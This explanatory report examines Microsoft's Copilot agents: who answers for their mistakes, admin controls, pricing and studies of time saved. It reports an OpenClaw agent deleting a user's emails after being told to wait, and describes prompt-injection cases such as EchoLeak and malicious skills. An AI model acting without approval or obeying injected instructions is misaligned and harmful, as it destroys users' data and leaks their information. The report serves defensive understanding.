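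Sebastian's queue solves this differently, by holding questions until the user has time for them. Forty drafts at half a minute each still take twenty minutes to review, so the order matters. If the queue ranks a message with a noon deadline 35th, the user may reach it after the deadline.

### Whom are colleagues dealing with?

If the marketing manager edits a draft from such a queue and sends it herself, the message is hers. When Robin answers a colleague who mentions it in a thread, anyone who knows that Robin is an agent can see that the reply came from an agent. A new employee might not know this, so companies could require names like "Robin, Anna's Autopilot".

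Messages that nobody asked for are harder to interpret. Robin writes to the photographer, "Could you send the final pictures by Thursday?" The manager may have set that deadline, or Robin may have inferred it from the printing schedule. The photographer should probably cancel his other plans if the manager set it, but could ask for Monday if Robin inferred it. A junior employee is even less likely than the photographer to question a date that seems to come from the boss.

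The same uncertainty applies to messages sent to Robin. The photographer replies to Robin that he is ill and the pictures will be late, and believes he has informed the manager. If Robin only notes the new date and rearranges the schedule, the manager doesn't find out until the printer calls. A team that uses Autopilots needs a rule for this, perhaps that news about money, deadlines or people's health always goes directly to the human.

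Confidentiality is a further problem in group conversations, because Robin may be able to read much of the manager's mail and the other people in the thread can't. Microsoft said that Scout applies an organisation's sensitivity labels and data loss prevention rules before it sends or writes anything. That protects a contract marked "Confidential", but it does less for an unlabelled email in which the manager told her boss that she wants a different photographer next year. A human assistant would know not to mention this in front of the photographer.

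As more employees get an Autopilot, some of these conversations will be only between agents. The photographer's agent and the manager's agent could agree on a Monday appointment without either person knowing, and the record would look as if both people had agreed to it themselves.

### Who answers for its mistakes?

Microsoft stresses that the agent has its own identity, so its work can be attributed to "a known actor", and that people can tell whose authority it was using. According to The American Bazaar, every action by Scout also left an audit trail. A company can therefore establish what happened, which it couldn't do if the agent borrowed an employee's password. But an agent can't repay money or lose its job, so some person or company has to answer for what it did.

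The organisation names a manager for autopilots like DocHelper. The natural candidate for that role with a personal Autopilot is its user. That seems fair in the case of the hotel bill, because the marketing manager saw the form, approved it and claimed the money for herself.

It seems less fair if Robin quotes a retailer last year's price in a message its user never saw. The user set the goal that led to the message, but an administrator allowed Robin to send it without approval, and the company decided to use such agents. The retailer doesn't need to care about any of this and will hold the company to the price if it can.

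A Canadian case suggests how a court might decide who is responsible for an agent's actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued, in the tribunal's reading, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. It was a small claim, and the decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere. Still, a company would probably also fail if it argued that having a name and an Entra account made its agent a separate legal entity.

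Inside the company, it makes sense to hold whoever could have prevented the mistake responsible. The user is then responsible for the goals she wrote and the actions she approved, and the IT department for what it let the agent do alone. If an employer blames the user for everything, careful employees won't want an Autopilot, or they will approve each step by hand and save no time.

Autopilot keeps working while its user is away, which Microsoft advertises as a strength. But if the marketing manager spends two weeks hiking without a phone, nobody will answer Robin's questions or read its Friday list. A human assistant would turn to the manager's deputy. Microsoft's description doesn't mention a deputy for the Autopilot's user, so before she leaves, the manager should limit Robin's goals to work that can safely go unsupervised for two weeks.

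## How administrators limit and watch the agents

Constantin reports Jacob Andreou's remark that the autonomy and flexibility of a good long-running agent are what terrify IT administrators. An agent chooses its own steps, so administrators have to approve it without knowing roughly what it will do, as they would with an ordinary program. Microsoft's controls limit what an agent can access, require a person's consent for some actions, and record what the agent did.

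### Access, location and approval

Autopilot has its own page in the Microsoft 365 admin center where, according to Microsoft, administrators set up the service and see requests from employees waiting for access. In the Copilot settings, they choose who can have an Autopilot. The IT department can use the list of requests to ask what each agent is for. The marketing manager who wants Robin to chase suppliers is an easy case. The head of payroll, whose mailbox contains salary details and sick notes, might have to wait until the department has tightened the other settings.

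Microsoft required administrators to sign an opt-in for Scout because it could send data outside Microsoft 365 to other services that run AI models, such as GitHub. It is unclear whether Autopilot still sends data this way, so a company with strict rules about where its data may go should ask before switching it on.

Administrators can also restrict Autopilot's sessions to Microsoft's cloud or allow them on managed devices too, meaning computers the company controls. Cloud-only is safer because if a session goes wrong, Robin can still do damage in Microsoft 365, but not in the programs the manager has left signed in on her laptop. Some jobs need the laptop, though, such as those that use old design software that runs nowhere else. *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (Nair, 2026) describes new Intune policies that restrict what agents on company computers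 can do and access.

The remaining setting determines whether Autopilot's actions go through without approval. Its default is unclear. In Scout, automatic approval was off by default, and users had to turn it on separately for each kind of ability. A Scout action could run automatically, wait for the user's approval or be blocked, and dangerous commands were blocked by default. If a user selected "Always allow" on a request, Scout then approved similar actions automatically. Administrators could also define which actions and destinations Scout could use, according to Petri's *Microsoft Scout*.

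A Guide to Cloud (2026), a practitioner's website, considered Scout's defaults sensible for most companies but suggested stricter ones for regulated industries and public bodies. It also pointed out that some settings were in the admin center, others were in Scout itself, and a few existed only as policies, with no switch on any screen. An administrator who checked only one place could easily miss the other settings.

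### Whose permissions does an agent have?

An agent can borrow its user's access or have access of its own, and the difference matters when something goes wrong.

When software acts for a signed-in user, Microsoft's identity system lets it do only what both the user and the software have permission to do. Suppose the marketing manager can edit 5,000 files, but an administrator has given Robin permission only to read files. Robin can then read those 5,000 files but can't edit them. If the manager loses access to a folder, Robin loses access too.

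An agent with its own account may be able to open files that the person talking to it can't. DocHelper, the document-reading agent that Baeke built, has its own account, as do some of the agents in Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* (2026). Baeke explains that when an administrator grants permissions to DocHelper's blueprint, every agent later created from that blueprint gets the same baseline. This saves a lot of work, but it also means that if those permissions are too broad, they are too broad for every one of those agents.

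Robin has its own identity, but it also seems able to use at least part of the manager's access, since it can find receipts in her inbox. Microsoft says Autopilot respects the permissions an organisation sets, but it is less clear whose permissions apply when a colleague asks Robin something in Teams. If the manager's apply, the colleague could learn things from Robin that he can't look up himself.

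### What Agent 365 records

Every Autopilot has an entry in Agent 365, which Microsoft released in May 2026. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents there by mid-November. That is roughly one for every nine Microsoft 365 business seats, though many of the agents may be inactive.

Agent 365 also covers agents from other companies' platforms. It shows administrators what each agent is, where it was made, who owns it and which tools it uses. For some platforms, they can also see what people asked the agent to do, what it did, which models and tools it called, and whether it succeeded. In November Microsoft began giving these agents, including those from Google, Salesforce, Anthropic and OpenAI, identities in Entra, and it planned to finish in December. Once an agent has an identity, an administrator can withdraw its access much as they would close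 a former employee's account.

The separate reports on Autopilot mostly cover usage, including the most active groups, the most popular tools and models, and spending. An administrator who wants to know why Robin wrote to a particular supplier needs the record of that action.

Nobody can manage millions of agents by hand, so administrators can set rules that block risky agents, delete inactive ones and transfer ownerless ones to a manager. Microsoft described its plans for this feature in *Admins will be able to define rules to automate agent lifecycle management* (2025) and has since released it. Administrators can also restrict which types of agent employees may use and who may share them, and can use Microsoft's templates to apply preset policies to new agents.

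Agent 365 also continuously updates its view of each agent's risk, a feature that was still in preview in November. Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) describes controls that reduce an agent's access as its risk score rises. The comparison with insiders is good because a hijacked agent, like a dishonest employee, already has a valid account. But some of these controls require E7, Microsoft's top licence for large organisations, so a small charity has to use simpler settings.

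### One email to a supplier

Suppose the boxes for the coffee machine are late, Robin is handling the correspondence, and the company has left automatic approval off. Microsoft has described several of the checks below for Copilot or Scout, and Autopilot presumably has them too.

The supplier's message arrives on Thursday night. Microsoft's filters check it for hidden instructions before Robin acts on it. Robin then searches for the launch schedule, and file permissions limit what it can find. It finds the schedule but not the purchasing department's notes on rival suppliers, which the manager can't open either.

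Robin drafts a reply and attaches the schedule. If the file is labeled "Confidential" and the company has a rule against sending such files outside the company, the rule should block the attachment. If the file has no label, it may well be sent.

On Friday morning the manager finds the draft waiting for her approval. In it, Robin asks for delivery by May 12, although the launch has moved to May 19. The earlier checks could not catch the outdated date because it breaks no security rule. If automatic approval had been on, the email would have gone out during the night.

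Once the manager approves the corrected email, Robin sends it and the action is recorded in the audit trail. If the supplier later complains, an administrator can use that record to confirm that Robin wrote the email. The administrator can also restrict Robin without locking the manager out of her own account, but can't remove the email from the supplier's mailbox.

### Files that too many people can open

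In many companies, file permissions are looser than they should be. In September, Tony Redmond, an independent Microsoft 365 expert, looked back at the 42 months since Microsoft first announced its office Copilot. In *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, Redmond (2026) calls the original lack of guardrails staggering and describes AI moving freely across SharePoint.

Files are usually overshared for convenience. For example, someone shares a folder with the whole company because adding eight names takes longer, and nobody restricts access when the project ends.

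In Chat, Copilot brings up a file from such a folder only after an employee asks a question. But Robin may come across the file at night while preparing a letter to a supplier and use a figure from it. The manager has never seen the folder, so she has no reason to suspect the figure is confidential, and her approval offers little protection.

Microsoft offers reports on widely shared sites and a setting that keeps chosen sites out of Copilot's search. The setting works quickly, but it doesn't change who can open the files. Correcting the permissions takes much longer, because often only the people who made a folder know who should see it. Microsoft (2026) also counts the ability to recover after something goes wrong as part of governing SharePoint for agents, which is sensible because agents that can edit files can also ruin them.

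Labels are a second layer of protection, and they have failed too. In January 2026 Microsoft discovered that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even when companies had correctly set up a rule to keep Copilot away from them. The cause was an error in Microsoft's code. Microsoft began to roll out a fix in early February and said that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see.

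### Instructions hidden in text

Prompt injection is harder to fix than a bad permission because a language model receives its user's request and the text of an email as a single sequence of words, and it cannot reliably separate instructions from other text.

The best-known security flaw in Copilot is EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Its researchers showed that an email from outside the organization could cause Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak internal information when the recipient later asked it an ordinary question. The recipient didn't have to click on anything or even open the email. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. In January 2026 another security company, Varonis, described an attack on the consumer Copilot that required the user to click one link. Microsoft had fixed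 the flaw by the time Varonis published the attack.

Microsoft tries to block such instructions with classifiers, which are models trained to recognise them, along with other filters and continuous monitoring. Adversa AI's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Agent Security Risks* concludes that these guardrails reduce the danger but don't remove it, and points out that independent researchers have repeatedly got past them. Adversa AI sells security testing for AI systems, so it benefits from such findings. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which has no such commercial interest, similarly warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and advised organisations to limit the harm a successful attack can do.

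The programmer Simon Willison considers an agent dangerous when it can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send information out. Robin does all three when it answers a supplier. The company can't easily take away the first two abilities, because the job depends on them. But it can require approval for everything that leaves the organisation, which probably reduces the risk more than any other setting available to an administrator. The rule should also cover web forms that Robin fills in on its Remote Computer, since they can send information out just as emails can.

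An Autopilot is more exposed than Chat because it reads new messages when its user isn't there to notice odd behaviour, and because it has a memory. If a false claim from an email, such as "this supplier's bank details have changed", gets into the memory, Robin may act on it weeks after someone deletes the email.

### What went wrong with OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the open-source agent behind Scout, had serious security problems within weeks of becoming popular. In early 2026, researchers found that a malicious link could give an attacker control of a user's agent, and the project fixed the flaw at the end of January. Soon afterwards, the security company Koi examined 2,857 skills in OpenClaw's public catalogue and found 341 malicious ones disguised as useful ones.

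In February, Microsoft's security researchers told companies to treat OpenClaw as untrusted software with lasting access to passwords and accounts, and not to run it on an ordinary work computer. They said anyone who wanted to test it should use a separate machine with accounts made for the purpose.

Less than four months after the February advice, Microsoft released Scout for people to install on their work computers. The release didn't simply contradict that advice, because Microsoft had added its own controls, but Scout could by default ask to run commands on the user's machine. Autopilot's cloud sessions and an approved list of plugins are closer to the advice, and the list should keep out most malicious add-ons. An administrator who allows sessions on managed devices gives up some of the separation that cloud sessions provide.

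There is no known security incident involving Autopilot itself. By early December, its first Frontier customers had been able to use it for less than three weeks, so the lack of known incidents is weak evidence that it is safe.

### Approval without reading

Another OpenClaw accident involved no attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked her agent to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she agreed. It began deleting them anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Her inbox was so large that the software had condensed the conversation to make room and lost her instruction to wait.

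A user might write "ask me before you contact a supplier" in an Autopilot's goal. If that instruction is only text in the model's prompt, the model can fail to follow it. An approval setting that the surrounding software enforces is much safer, because the software won't send the email until someone approves it.

Approving requests can become a habit, however. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that people were careless. But if Robin makes 40 requests a day and one in 200 is wrong, the manager sees only about one bad request each working week and has to recognise it from a short preview.

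More approval requests would make this worse. It would be better to require approval only for messages to outsiders, payments and changes to other people's files. Scout allowed this kind of distinction. If Autopilot's setting turns out to be a single switch for everything, administrators will have to choose between too many requests and none.

"Always allow" needs particular care. The manager may click it after a reminder to the printer, intending to approve only reminders, but the software may treat a price offer to a retailer as a similar action. Administrators of sensitive departments would be wise to remove the option if they can.

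### Who watches the agents?

Quickenden asks this about Autopilot and thinks Microsoft has an advantage with companies that already use its security products, because they can watch agents with the same tools they use to watch people. He also points to Microsoft Perception, a system of several AI agents for security work that became generally available at Ignite. Microsoft reasons that attackers now use AI to work at machine speed, so defenders need to do the same. These security agents will also need supervision, although their job is narrower than Robin's.

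All of this depends on complete records, which Copilot hasn't always kept. In July 2025 Zack Korman, the technology chief of the security company Pistachio, found that Copilot could summarise a file without leaving the usual entry in the audit log. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read documents unnoticed. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August but told Korman it didn't plan to inform customers, so companies that had relied on the log had no reason to check for missing entries.

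Agents that never appear in the registry are another problem. In *Autonomous Agents in Real Life*, Heil (2026) and two other specialists in governing Microsoft 365 discussed the agents they run themselves, and repeatedly found that agents become harder to govern as they become easier to use. Microsoft has added tools to find agents on employees' computers, but these don't cover an employee who pastes a supplier's contract into an agent on a private laptop. She is more likely to do that if the approved agent stops to ask her about every calendar entry.

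## What the new Copilot costs

Microsoft charges for agents by the amount of work they do, so an agent that works through the night keeps adding to the bill.

### What the licence covers

According to Microsoft's pricing page, the licence covers Chat and Copilot in the Office programs. Microsoft charges by use for Cowork, Code, Autopilot and the Work IQ APIs, which let other software search an organisation's material. It therefore charges extra for tasks delegated in Home, but not for questions. Journalists disagreed about this at first. Millward wrote that Home, Code and Autopilot are all billed by use, while Office Watch correctly counted Chat as part of the licence.

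The licence also covers ready-made agents such as Researcher, and the searches Copilot itself makes through Work IQ. But it includes no free allowance for Cowork, as NPI's *The New Economics of Microsoft Copilot* points out. Someone who wanted only Cowork would have to pay $360 a year for the licence before running any tasks.

The cost of the most advanced models is less clear. Office Watch says models such as Astra and Fable are billed by usage wherever people use them. Microsoft's list of paid extras names services but no models, so an employee who manually selects one of these models in Chat may want to check afterwards whether her credit balance has changed.

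The list will probably grow. *Updates to the Copilot Premium pricing model* (Asböck, 2026) adds parts of Copilot in SharePoint to it, and Microsoft says more services may follow. After Ignite, Office Watch warned that several features need credits or another licence even though they sound included.

### What a credit buys

According to Microsoft's *Copilot Credits licensing guidance*, Cowork tasks use Copilot Credits, which cost $0.01 each. The number of credits a task uses depends on the AI model, the material Copilot looks up, the tools it uses and how much it has to run in Microsoft's cloud. Two requests of the same length can therefore have very different prices.

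In late September, Office Watch complained that Microsoft had published no list of what a typical Code project or a day of Autopilot costs. Microsoft had given estimates for Cowork tasks since June, and in September it added some for apps that people build in Cowork. A section on Code followed in October, according to Licensing School's *Copilot Credits Guide* (2026).

| Work | Estimated credits | Price |
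|---|---|---|
| Light Cowork task | 100–300 | $1–3 |
| Medium Cowork task | 400–700 | $4–7 |
| Heavy Cowork task | Over 700 | Over $7 |
| Building a simple app in Cowork | 250–450 | $2.50–4.50 |
| Building a complex app in Cowork | 700–1,350 or more | $7–13.50 or more |
| Hosting an app for a handful of people | 10–50 a month | $0.10–0.50 a month |
| Hosting an app for a department | 300–500 a month | $3–5 a month |
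| Hosting an app for a whole company | 3,000–5,000 a month | $30–50 a month |

When Microsoft released Cowork, it explained that a light task uses a few sources and produces at most one result, while a medium task uses several sources and produces at least two. The account manager's briefing, usage analysis, slides and follow-up plan would be a medium or heavy task, so she might spend $5 or $10 on one customer meeting. If Code uses about as many credits as Cowork, the bookkeeper's invoice tracker would cost a few dollars to build. Hosting it for a small group would cost less than a dollar a month.

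Microsoft calls these figures rough and has already changed them. Licensing School reports that in July Microsoft raised the minimum for a light task from 70 credits to 100 and lowered the threshold for a heavy one from 1,500 to 700. The estimates are per prompt, so a briefing that needs two rounds of corrections will cost more than the table shows.

Buyers most need a cost estimate for Autopilot, because it decides how much work a goal requires, but there is no known estimate. The closest thing to a public estimate comes from Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business. At Ignite, he showed how Copilot had helped him prepare a keynote, with research, an outline, slides, a customer tracker and a 3D demonstration, and how he had then set up an Autopilot to keep it all current. *Meter Made* (Shelton, 2026) reports that this took two hours of Althoff's time and about 10,000 credits,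 or $100. That includes setting up the Autopilot but presumably little of its later work.

### The bill for a firm of 100 people

A firm with 100 employees pays $36,000 a year if it buys the $30-a-month licence for all of them. It pays nothing more for Copilot as long as they use only Chat and the Office programs.

To estimate the rest, Microsoft recommends multiplying the number of users by the number of prompts each one sends and the price of each kind of prompt. The example uses 200 credits for a light task, 550 for a medium one and 1,000 for a heavy one. The first two are the midpoints of Microsoft's ranges. The third is a guess, since Microsoft gives no upper limit for heavy tasks.

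With moderate use, half of the 100 employees each give Cowork eight light tasks and two medium ones a month. That uses 2,700 credits per person, which cost $27. With heavy use, all 100 employees each delegate 20 light, 10 medium and 5 heavy tasks a month, or between one and two every working day. That uses 14,500 credits per person, which cost $145.

| Use of agents | Licences per year | Credits per year | Total per year |
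|---|---|---|---|
| None | $36,000 | $0 | $36,000 |
| Moderate | $36,000 | $16,200 | $52,200 |
| Heavy | $36,000 | $174,000 | $210,000 |
| Heavy, with a limit of $40 per person per month | $36,000 | $48,000 | $84,000 |

Apps add little to the total. Hosting ten departmental apps at 400 credits a month each would cost $480 a year. The table doesn't include Autopilot, which could add much more.

Shelton, who advises companies on Microsoft licences, made a similar calculation for an organisation with 6,000 licences. If one employee in ten did as much with Copilot each week as Althoff did for his keynote, the credits would cost $3.12 million a year, compared with $2.16 million for the licences. In the firm of 100, credits for ten such people would cost $52,000 a year, which is also more than all its licences cost.

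A firm of this size can pay less for licences by buying Copilot Business, the version for organisations with up to 300 users. It normally costs $21 per user per month, but Microsoft is selling it for $18 until December 31, 2026. This lowers the fixed cost to $21,600 in the first year and $25,200 a year afterwards. Copilot Business is also an add-on, but Microsoft sells it bundled with a Microsoft 365 plan too, from $23.50 per user per month for Business Standard with Copilot.

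The discounts on credits are smaller. A firm that buys a year's supply in advance saves 5% on 300,000 credits and 20% on 300 million. With moderate use, the firm of 100 needs about 1.6 million a year. It could buy 1.5 million at a 6% discount and save $900, but unused credits expire after a year. If it used fewer than 1.41 million, paying as it went would have been cheaper.

Microsoft also lists packs of 25,000 credits for $200 a month, which is 20% off. But Licensing School said in July that Microsoft was gradually removing such packs from its Dynamics 365 licensing documents, so buyers may want to ask how long they will remain on sale.

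### Setting a limit

Cowork is off until an administrator turns it on. In the Microsoft 365 admin center, the administrator chooses how the organisation pays and sets one or more spending policies, each covering specific groups of employees and services. For example, the sales department could have a larger budget than the warehouse and pay from its own account.

Each policy can have a monthly limit for the whole group and another for each person. Both are optional, but Microsoft's *Managing AI experiences enabled by usage-based billing* advises administrators to set the personal limit so that one employee can't use up everyone's credits. New policies include a setting, on by default, that adds paid services as Microsoft releases them. A firm that wants to decide on each service separately has to turn this setting off.

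Administrators can set up an email alert for when a group reaches a chosen share of its budget. The emails repeat weekly until the month ends or someone changes the limit. Administrators also get a separate alert when a user reaches 70% of a personal limit, and they can see which people, groups and services use the most credits. Employees can see their credit balance and usage history in Copilot.

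Employees who reach their limit lose access to the paid services until the first of the next month, unless an administrator approves a request for more credits. This is a nuisance in Cowork, where the user notices at once, but it could do more harm in Autopilot. If Robin, the marketing manager's agent, runs out of credits on the 20th while the manager is travelling, it may stop following up with the printer without anyone noticing. A firm that relies on an Autopilot should give it its own budget and send the alert to someone who will be at work.

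The controls covered only Cowork and the Work IQ APIs at first. Microsoft added Code and Managed Runtime in September and planned to add agents from Copilot Studio in October. *Protect your wallet* (Niiranen, 2026) describes a race between the teams at Microsoft that add paid features and the tools administrators need to control spending.

Chris Regan, managing partner of the Microsoft reseller B&R Business Solutions, told CRN that most of his customers still stay within what their licences cover. His company sets quotas for those who use agents more. Some employees he never expected to be heavy users exhaust their quotas a week into the month, then repeatedly ask for more. In the example above, a heavy user with a limit of 4,000 credits would run out after about eight days.

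Regan's account is one reseller's impression, and he didn't say whether the extra credits paid off. But it shows a problem with quotas. An administrator who gets a request for extra credits can see how many the employee has used, but needs to ask someone who knows the work whether they were worth the money.

### The change Microsoft postponed

Microsoft planned to turn on usage-based billing by default on November 2, 2026, for new Copilot Business subscriptions that small businesses buy through resellers, but it didn't do so. It had told administrators of the plan on September 21, in a notice reproduced in DeltaPulse's *Simplifying AI access* (2026).

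On October 2 Microsoft delayed default usage-based billing to December 1 and set a default limit of 4,000 credits, or $40, per user per month, which customers can change (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1*). On November 4 it postponed the change again, to between January and March 2027, saying it wanted to give its partners more time to prepare (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback*).

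Nicole Dezen, who heads Microsoft's partner business, argued that the default would make it simpler to bring in new customers and reduce "billing friction" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business*). That is a fair point for a small firm with no IT department, where an employee who tries Cowork may otherwise find that it doesn't work and never learn why.

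But such a firm is also the least likely to check its spending settings. With 100 Copilot Business licences at $18 each, it expects to pay $1,800 a month, but under the default limit its employees could spend another $4,000 on credits. Few firms would come close to that if Regan's customers are typical, but the limit is high for a default.

A different restriction did begin on November 2, when Microsoft started to limit how much people without a paid licence can use Copilot Chat. The limits applied first in organisations with up to 2,000 Microsoft 365 seats and a week later in larger ones. *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses* (Millward, 2026) reports that administrators can neither see nor change these limits, and that Microsoft doesn't publish them because they can vary during the day. This makes it harder for a firm to save money by buying licences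 for only half its staff, because it can't know in advance how much the other half will be able to use Copilot Chat.

### Is it fair to charge by use?

Microsoft argues that agents' tasks differ too much for a single price. One employee might ask Cowork to move a meeting, while another has it compare nearly 4,000 files, as one early customer did. With a flat price, light users would help pay for heavy users. Microsoft also expects costs to fall as models get cheaper, as Cowork gets better at matching models to tasks (part of what Auto does) and as searches and tools become more efficient.

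Office Watch describes the change as the end of "all you can eat" AI for a flat fee. Shelton sees budgeting as the main difficulty, because a licence has a known price but the bill for credits has no limit unless someone sets one. He advises companies to negotiate credit prices together with the licences, and to decide who is responsible for the spending before the first bill arrives.

Mustafa Suleyman also criticized the cost of AI on Microsoft's own stage, less than an hour after Althoff's demonstration. He said that technology and finance chiefs keep telling him their AI spending is soaring and that "the math just isn't sustainable". He offered cheaper models from Microsoft as the solution. Shelton objects that these lower the price of each unit of AI work without limiting how many units an agent uses. He cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the computing cost of each agent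 workflow will rise more than fivefold through 2028, even as the unit price falls.

Charging by use still seems fairer than a flat price that would have to cover people who work like Althoff every day. A stronger complaint is that customers learn the price of a task only afterwards, too late to decide whether it was worth running. Althoff's $100 was a bargain if it saved a senior executive a weekend. For an employee whose time costs the firm $40 an hour, the same work would have to save at least two and a half hours to pay for itself.

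### What households pay

In the United States, Microsoft 365 Personal costs $9.99 a month, Family $12.99 and Premium $19.99, according to ThePricer.

Microsoft plans to bring usage-based billing to these subscriptions too. The price of credits for households is not yet known, and it is unclear whether the person who pays for a Family plan will be able to limit other members' spending.

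## Evidence on time saved and reliability

A company gets its money back on Copilot only if its employees save enough time. No one is known to have independently measured how much time the new app, Cowork or Autopilot saves, probably because the redesign is too recent. Microsoft made Home generally available in November, and the best study of an earlier Copilot followed workers for six months.

The only evidence so far is people's impressions. In *Copilot Cowork browser use*, Nopanen (2026) tried a function that lets Cowork open websites in a hidden browser tab with the user's own sign-ins. Nopanen had Cowork build an agent, run it and turn the output into a report and an email. Nopanen was enthusiastic, but the test was informal. In a forum post, *I paid Microsoft's premium Copilot agents to do my work*, Borg 386 relays a reviewer's worse experience with older Copilot agents for research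 and analysis. The reviewer got nothing useful from them, and when a file link didn't work, one agent suggested making the file in Google Sheets.

Microsoft reports in *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* that Researcher, with an added feature called Critique, beat every other research system in the comparison on DRACO, a set of 100 complex research tasks. Microsoft measured its own product and took the competitors' scores from an earlier paper. A buyer can learn little about Cowork from this result, because Cowork also has to send emails and build slides.

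### A randomised trial of the first office Copilot

The strongest evidence on any version of Copilot comes from *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). The researchers followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. The firms gave a randomly chosen half of these workers a Copilot licence, so keen employees were equally likely to be in either group. The researchers used activity logs from Outlook, Teams and Word instead of asking people how much time they had saved. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft and the fourth for Harvard Business School.

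Before the trial, the workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot reduced this by an average of 1.3 hours, counting people who hardly used it. For those who used it in at least half of the weeks, the researchers estimate a reduction of 3.6 hours, or 31%. This estimate is too high if occasional users also saved time, because it attributes all of the savings to regular users.

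Regular users answered about as many email conversations as before and gained almost four hours a week of email-free time in blocks of at least 30 minutes. Their time in meetings didn't change, although people used Copilot more in Teams than in any other program. Their time in Word and the number of documents they completed didn't change either, but they finished documents they wrote with colleagues about three days sooner, a reduction of 25%.

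Dillon and colleagues think coordination explains the difference. Employees can change how they handle their own inbox, but they need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. The researchers couldn't see the content of anyone's work, so they don't know whether the emails got better or worse, or what people did with the time they saved.

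A companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), reports that 38% of people who received a Copilot licence used it in an average week. The rate ranged from 9% to 75% across firms.

### The British government's trials

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day per person. Twelve public bodies gave licences to 20,000 employees for the last three months of 2024, and 7,115 of them answered a survey. Each chose a range for the time they saved daily, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The service averaged the midpoints and counted the top range as 60 minutes. The experiment had no comparison group.

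Respondents also used Copilot more than other licence holders. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, while around 20% of all licence holders hadn't used it in the previous month, according to usage data. The average saving per licence was therefore probably below 26 minutes.

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve bodies, also ran its own, more careful study. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 300 of about 1,000 licence holders kept a diary for a week. They recorded 1,424 uses of Copilot, noting how long each took and estimating how long it would have taken without Copilot. If they hadn't used the output, or had done the task only because they had Copilot, the department counted the time as lost. After this correction, Copilot still saved an average of 1.3 hours on drafting a document. The reported saving of 0.8 hours on presentations fell to zero,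 and scheduling took 0.6 hours longer with Copilot.

The department then watched 11 people work, six with Copilot and five without. A second analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot. The table shows the average times in minutes and seconds, and accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
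| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |

The sample was so small that one skilled Excel user could have changed the result in the first row, and the department treats these results as supplementary. It found no robust evidence that the time saved made staff more productive, but it collected little data on that question.

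The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 users and 2,535 colleagues without a licence, adjusting for differences in their jobs, backgrounds and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. But the users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, the department had no figures from before the trial, and the result relied on people's own estimates.

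### Why estimates and measurements disagree

The studies found fairly similar total savings. The randomised trial found a saving of 1.3 hours a week on email alone, or about 15 minutes per working day, compared with the 19 and 26 minutes that civil servants reported for all their work. The findings differ more on which tasks save time. Respondents to the cross-government survey reported their largest saving, 24 minutes, in drafting documents, but the logs from the randomised trial show no drop in the time people spent in Word.

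These were different workers, which may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that people have to guess how long a draft would have taken without Copilot. Someone who gets a first draft in two minutes and then spends half an hour improving it may remember the two minutes. The Australian government's trial, with nearly 5,765 licences, also relied on such guesses. The *Methodological limitations* page of its evaluation warns that they may be too high or too low.

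Estimates of time saved also leave out quality. In the British test, people who made slides with Copilot finished almost eight minutes sooner and could have reported that as a saving, but their slides scored 1.5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for those made without it. If a colleague then spent half an hour correcting the slides, the team would lose time overall, but the first person's estimate wouldn't include that half hour.

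Logs miss some things too. Dillon and colleagues started timing when a worker opened an email in Outlook. If the account manager reads Chat's summary of her inbox instead, the log presumably shows less time on email, even if she spends just as long on the summary.

### Agents on realistic office work

Benchmarks measure the quality of an agent's work, which time studies miss. Researchers give every agent the same files and instructions and score its output. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 use tasks similar to the work Microsoft wants to give Cowork and Autopilot, though there is no known score for Copilot on either.

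*EvoCowork* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) tests AI agents on 240 tasks, divided equally among presentations, documents, spreadsheets and jobs that involve several kinds of file. Its software checks, for example, whether a spreadsheet has a working formula behind the right number and whether a report agrees with its workbook. The best combination was GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, running in Anthropic's Claude Code. It averaged 42.25 out of 100 overall, 30.62 on the jobs with several kinds of file, 83 on the easiest fifth of the tasks and 11 on the hardest fifth. Agents can earn partial credit, so the 42.25 average doesn't mean that it completed 42% of the tasks. The main comparison covers only GLM 5.3 and Claude Sonnet 5, neither of which is among the strongest models of late 2026.

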